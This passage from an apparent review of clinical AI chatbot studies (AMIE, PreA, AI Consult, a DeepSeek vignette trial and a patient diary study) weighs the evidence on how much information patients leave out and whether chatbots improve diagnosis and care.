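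The most useful evidence on input loss comes from the conversations that went badly. Brodeur and colleagues separated the 55 conversations in which AMIE's first suggestion was right from the other 43, and had a language model grade AMIE's working list after each message. In the successful conversations, the list was more accurate from the start and improved as the patient answered questions. In the others, it ended no better than it began, yet AMIE's confidence still rose. A chatbot that starts with the wrong idea may keep asking about the wrong things. Some of those patients may also have had illnesses that nobody could diagnose without an examination or a test.

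The study appeared in The Lancet in October 2026. Schaekermann (2026) announced it under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, which is more hopeful than the evidence supports. Doctors found AMIE's material helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and returned a survey. Ten of the doctors said in interviews that patients arrived with clearer stories, which left more time for discussion. But patients who volunteer for such a study may be well organised anyway, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much AMIE contributed.

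### Trials of chatbots before a visit

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. The analysis included 2,069 people, about a fifth of them relatives or other carers. One group used PreA alone before seeing a specialist, another used it with help from staff, and the third did not use it. PreA asked about the illness for about three and a half minutes, then gave the specialist a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist decided what to do.

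| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Value of the report, rated by specialists (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

The last row makes PreA look better than it should, because the control group's report gave only the patient's age and sex. Help from staff made no significant difference to any of these results, which suggests that patients could use PreA on their own.

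It is less clear that the specialists made better decisions. Tao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in what specialists wrote about the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They see this as evidence that specialists did not simply copy PreA. But if PreA had often uncovered facts that specialists would otherwise have missed, at least some of their diagnoses or tests would probably have changed.

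PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In more than a quarter of cases, the specialist had written down no diagnosis to compare. The specialists had read PreA's report first, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that its diagnoses were right.

In the Google Health app trial, Tan and colleagues found that people felt better prepared after using a structured assistant than after using a minimal chatbot. Two weeks later, they surveyed users about their appointments. Among the 59 respondents who had seen a clinician by then, 72% of the structured assistant's users had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 69% of the minimal chatbot's users. Because only 13 of the 59 had used the minimal chatbot, the true difference could be 25 points or more in either direction.

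Tan and colleagues also analysed only 802 of the 5,960 people they randomly assigned, mainly because the others never started a conversation with either chatbot. Among those who remained, 35% of conversations in the structured group were about a visit to a specialist, compared with 23% in the other group. Some of the difference in how prepared people felt could therefore come from the kind of visit they were expecting.

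Researchers can study input loss more directly by counting the facts in each history. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes a small study that reported more complete histories with a chatbot called Spine-GPT, using an 18-item measure. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients or clinicians in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

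A chatbot can also affect a visit by changing what the patient asks for. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan that randomly gives patients access to a chatbot when they book an appointment. The paper points out that the chatbot's advice may not be neutral and may shift the balance of authority between patient and doctor. A patient can follow a chatbot's suggestion to ask for a scan, but the doctor still has to agree.

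Clinicians have mostly checked the work of chatbots that answer patients outside an appointment. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, and say a physician has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Studies of such services can show whether they are safe with supervision, but not what patients would do with the chatbot's advice if nobody checked it.

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

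OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool running on GPT-4o that advised clinicians instead of patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 in all. AI Consult automatically checked what clinicians typed into the patient's record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any possible problems were. The clinician then decided whether to change anything.

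Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, so the tool may have prompted them to ask about facts they would otherwise have missed. Some of that improvement may only be better paperwork, because the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards.

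This design avoids two difficulties that patients face with a chatbot, because a trained clinician describes the case and the tool raises concerns without anyone having to ask the right question. Penda also coached its clinicians to act on the signals, so the coaching may have contributed as much to the improvement as the model did. Korom and colleagues did not score AI Consult alone on the same visits, so the study can show that clinicians improved but not how much of the tool's correct advice they ignored.

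### The DeepSeek trial

The trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology used vignettes, not real patients, but its 6,360 participants make it much larger than the Oxford trial. Participants answered first unaided and then with either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or a search engine, and the search group was not allowed to use AI chatbots. The researchers also tested the same two versions of DeepSeek alone on all the cases, so the trial can measure the team gap directly. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial records, data collection ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025. The registry entry, last updated that November, gives no results.

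With 48 cases, the trial will estimate DeepSeek's effect on new cases more precisely than a trial with ten would. If the effect varies from case to case as much as in the earlier example, the margin of error for new cases would be about 5 points instead of 9. The trial has 12 vignettes for each of four levels of care, so a quarter are emergencies, a far larger share than in ordinary use of an assistant.

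### What patients do over weeks of care

Trials that end after one conversation don't show how patients use a chatbot when they go back to it. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients to keep a diary of how they used language models during four weeks of care, and then interviewed them. The patients used the models to weigh up decisions, prepare for talking to clinicians and understand medical terms, as well as for company and reassurance. One patient, who had a perforated eardrum, used a model differently at different stages of the illness.

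Some patients also used what the model told them to negotiate with their clinicians. In the Oxford trial, a participant who left a correct suggestion out of the final answer got the case wrong. A real patient might mention the suggestion to a doctor, who could confirm it or explain why it doesn't fit. A fact missing from the first conversation could also come up in a later one, perhaps after a doctor has asked about it. A study limited to one session would count both omissions as losses, even if the patient later recovered from them.

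Repeated use could also make things worse. Someone who is sure that a sore calf is a pulled muscle may describe it that way every time, and each reply about stretching would make the idea seem more plausible. The diaries can't show how often either happens, because patients can't write down a fact they didn't know was important. Cao and colleagues also told participants at the start that language models don't replace medical care, which may have made them more careful than most users.

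### Whether the gap shrinks outside the laboratory

A study measuring the gap in ordinary use would need people who describe their own illness and make their own decisions, a control group, and an estimate of what the model could have done with all the facts. No study in this section has all three.

| Assistant | Who described the case | Who decided | Comparison group | Model-alone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
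| AMIE | Patient | Doctor | None | No |
| PreA | Patient or carer | Specialist | No chatbot | No |
| Google Health app | Patient | Clinician, at a later visit | Minimal chatbot | No |
| AI Consult | Clinician | Clinician | No assistant | No |
| DeepSeek | Participant with a vignette | Participant | Search engine | Yes |

Structured questioning probably reduces how much relevant information real patients leave out. The best evidence is the SymptomAI study of Fitbit users with symptoms of their own, but it didn't record what they decided to do. Nobody has measured how often real patients ignore correct advice, so they may do so as often as the Oxford participants did, or much less often.

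There is even less evidence about newer models, because no trial here randomly assigned patients to an older or a newer one. Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through their trial, after AMIE's replies became too slow. But comparing the two halves would reveal little, since each has only about 50 patients and other things may have changed over time.

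Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a real illness, but they could test whether acting as a patient changes what people tell a model. They could write vignettes from real patients' records and ask volunteers to consult the same model about them. Trials with vignettes would be overstating input loss if the volunteers often left out facts that the real patients had mentioned, and understating it if the volunteers mentioned more than the patients had.

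With a few additions, a study like the one in Boston could come close to measuring the gap. The patients already had appointments, so researchers could safely ask them after the conversation what they thought was wrong and how soon they would have sought care without an appointment. A random half of the patients could use their ordinary sources instead of the chatbot. The doctor would take a full history before reading any transcript, and the researchers would give that history to the same model to approximate the full-case cells of the four-cell design. Doctors would lose the benefit of reading the transcript in advance, but if they read it first, their notes would contain facts from it, and the doctor's history and the chatbot's would look more alike than they were.
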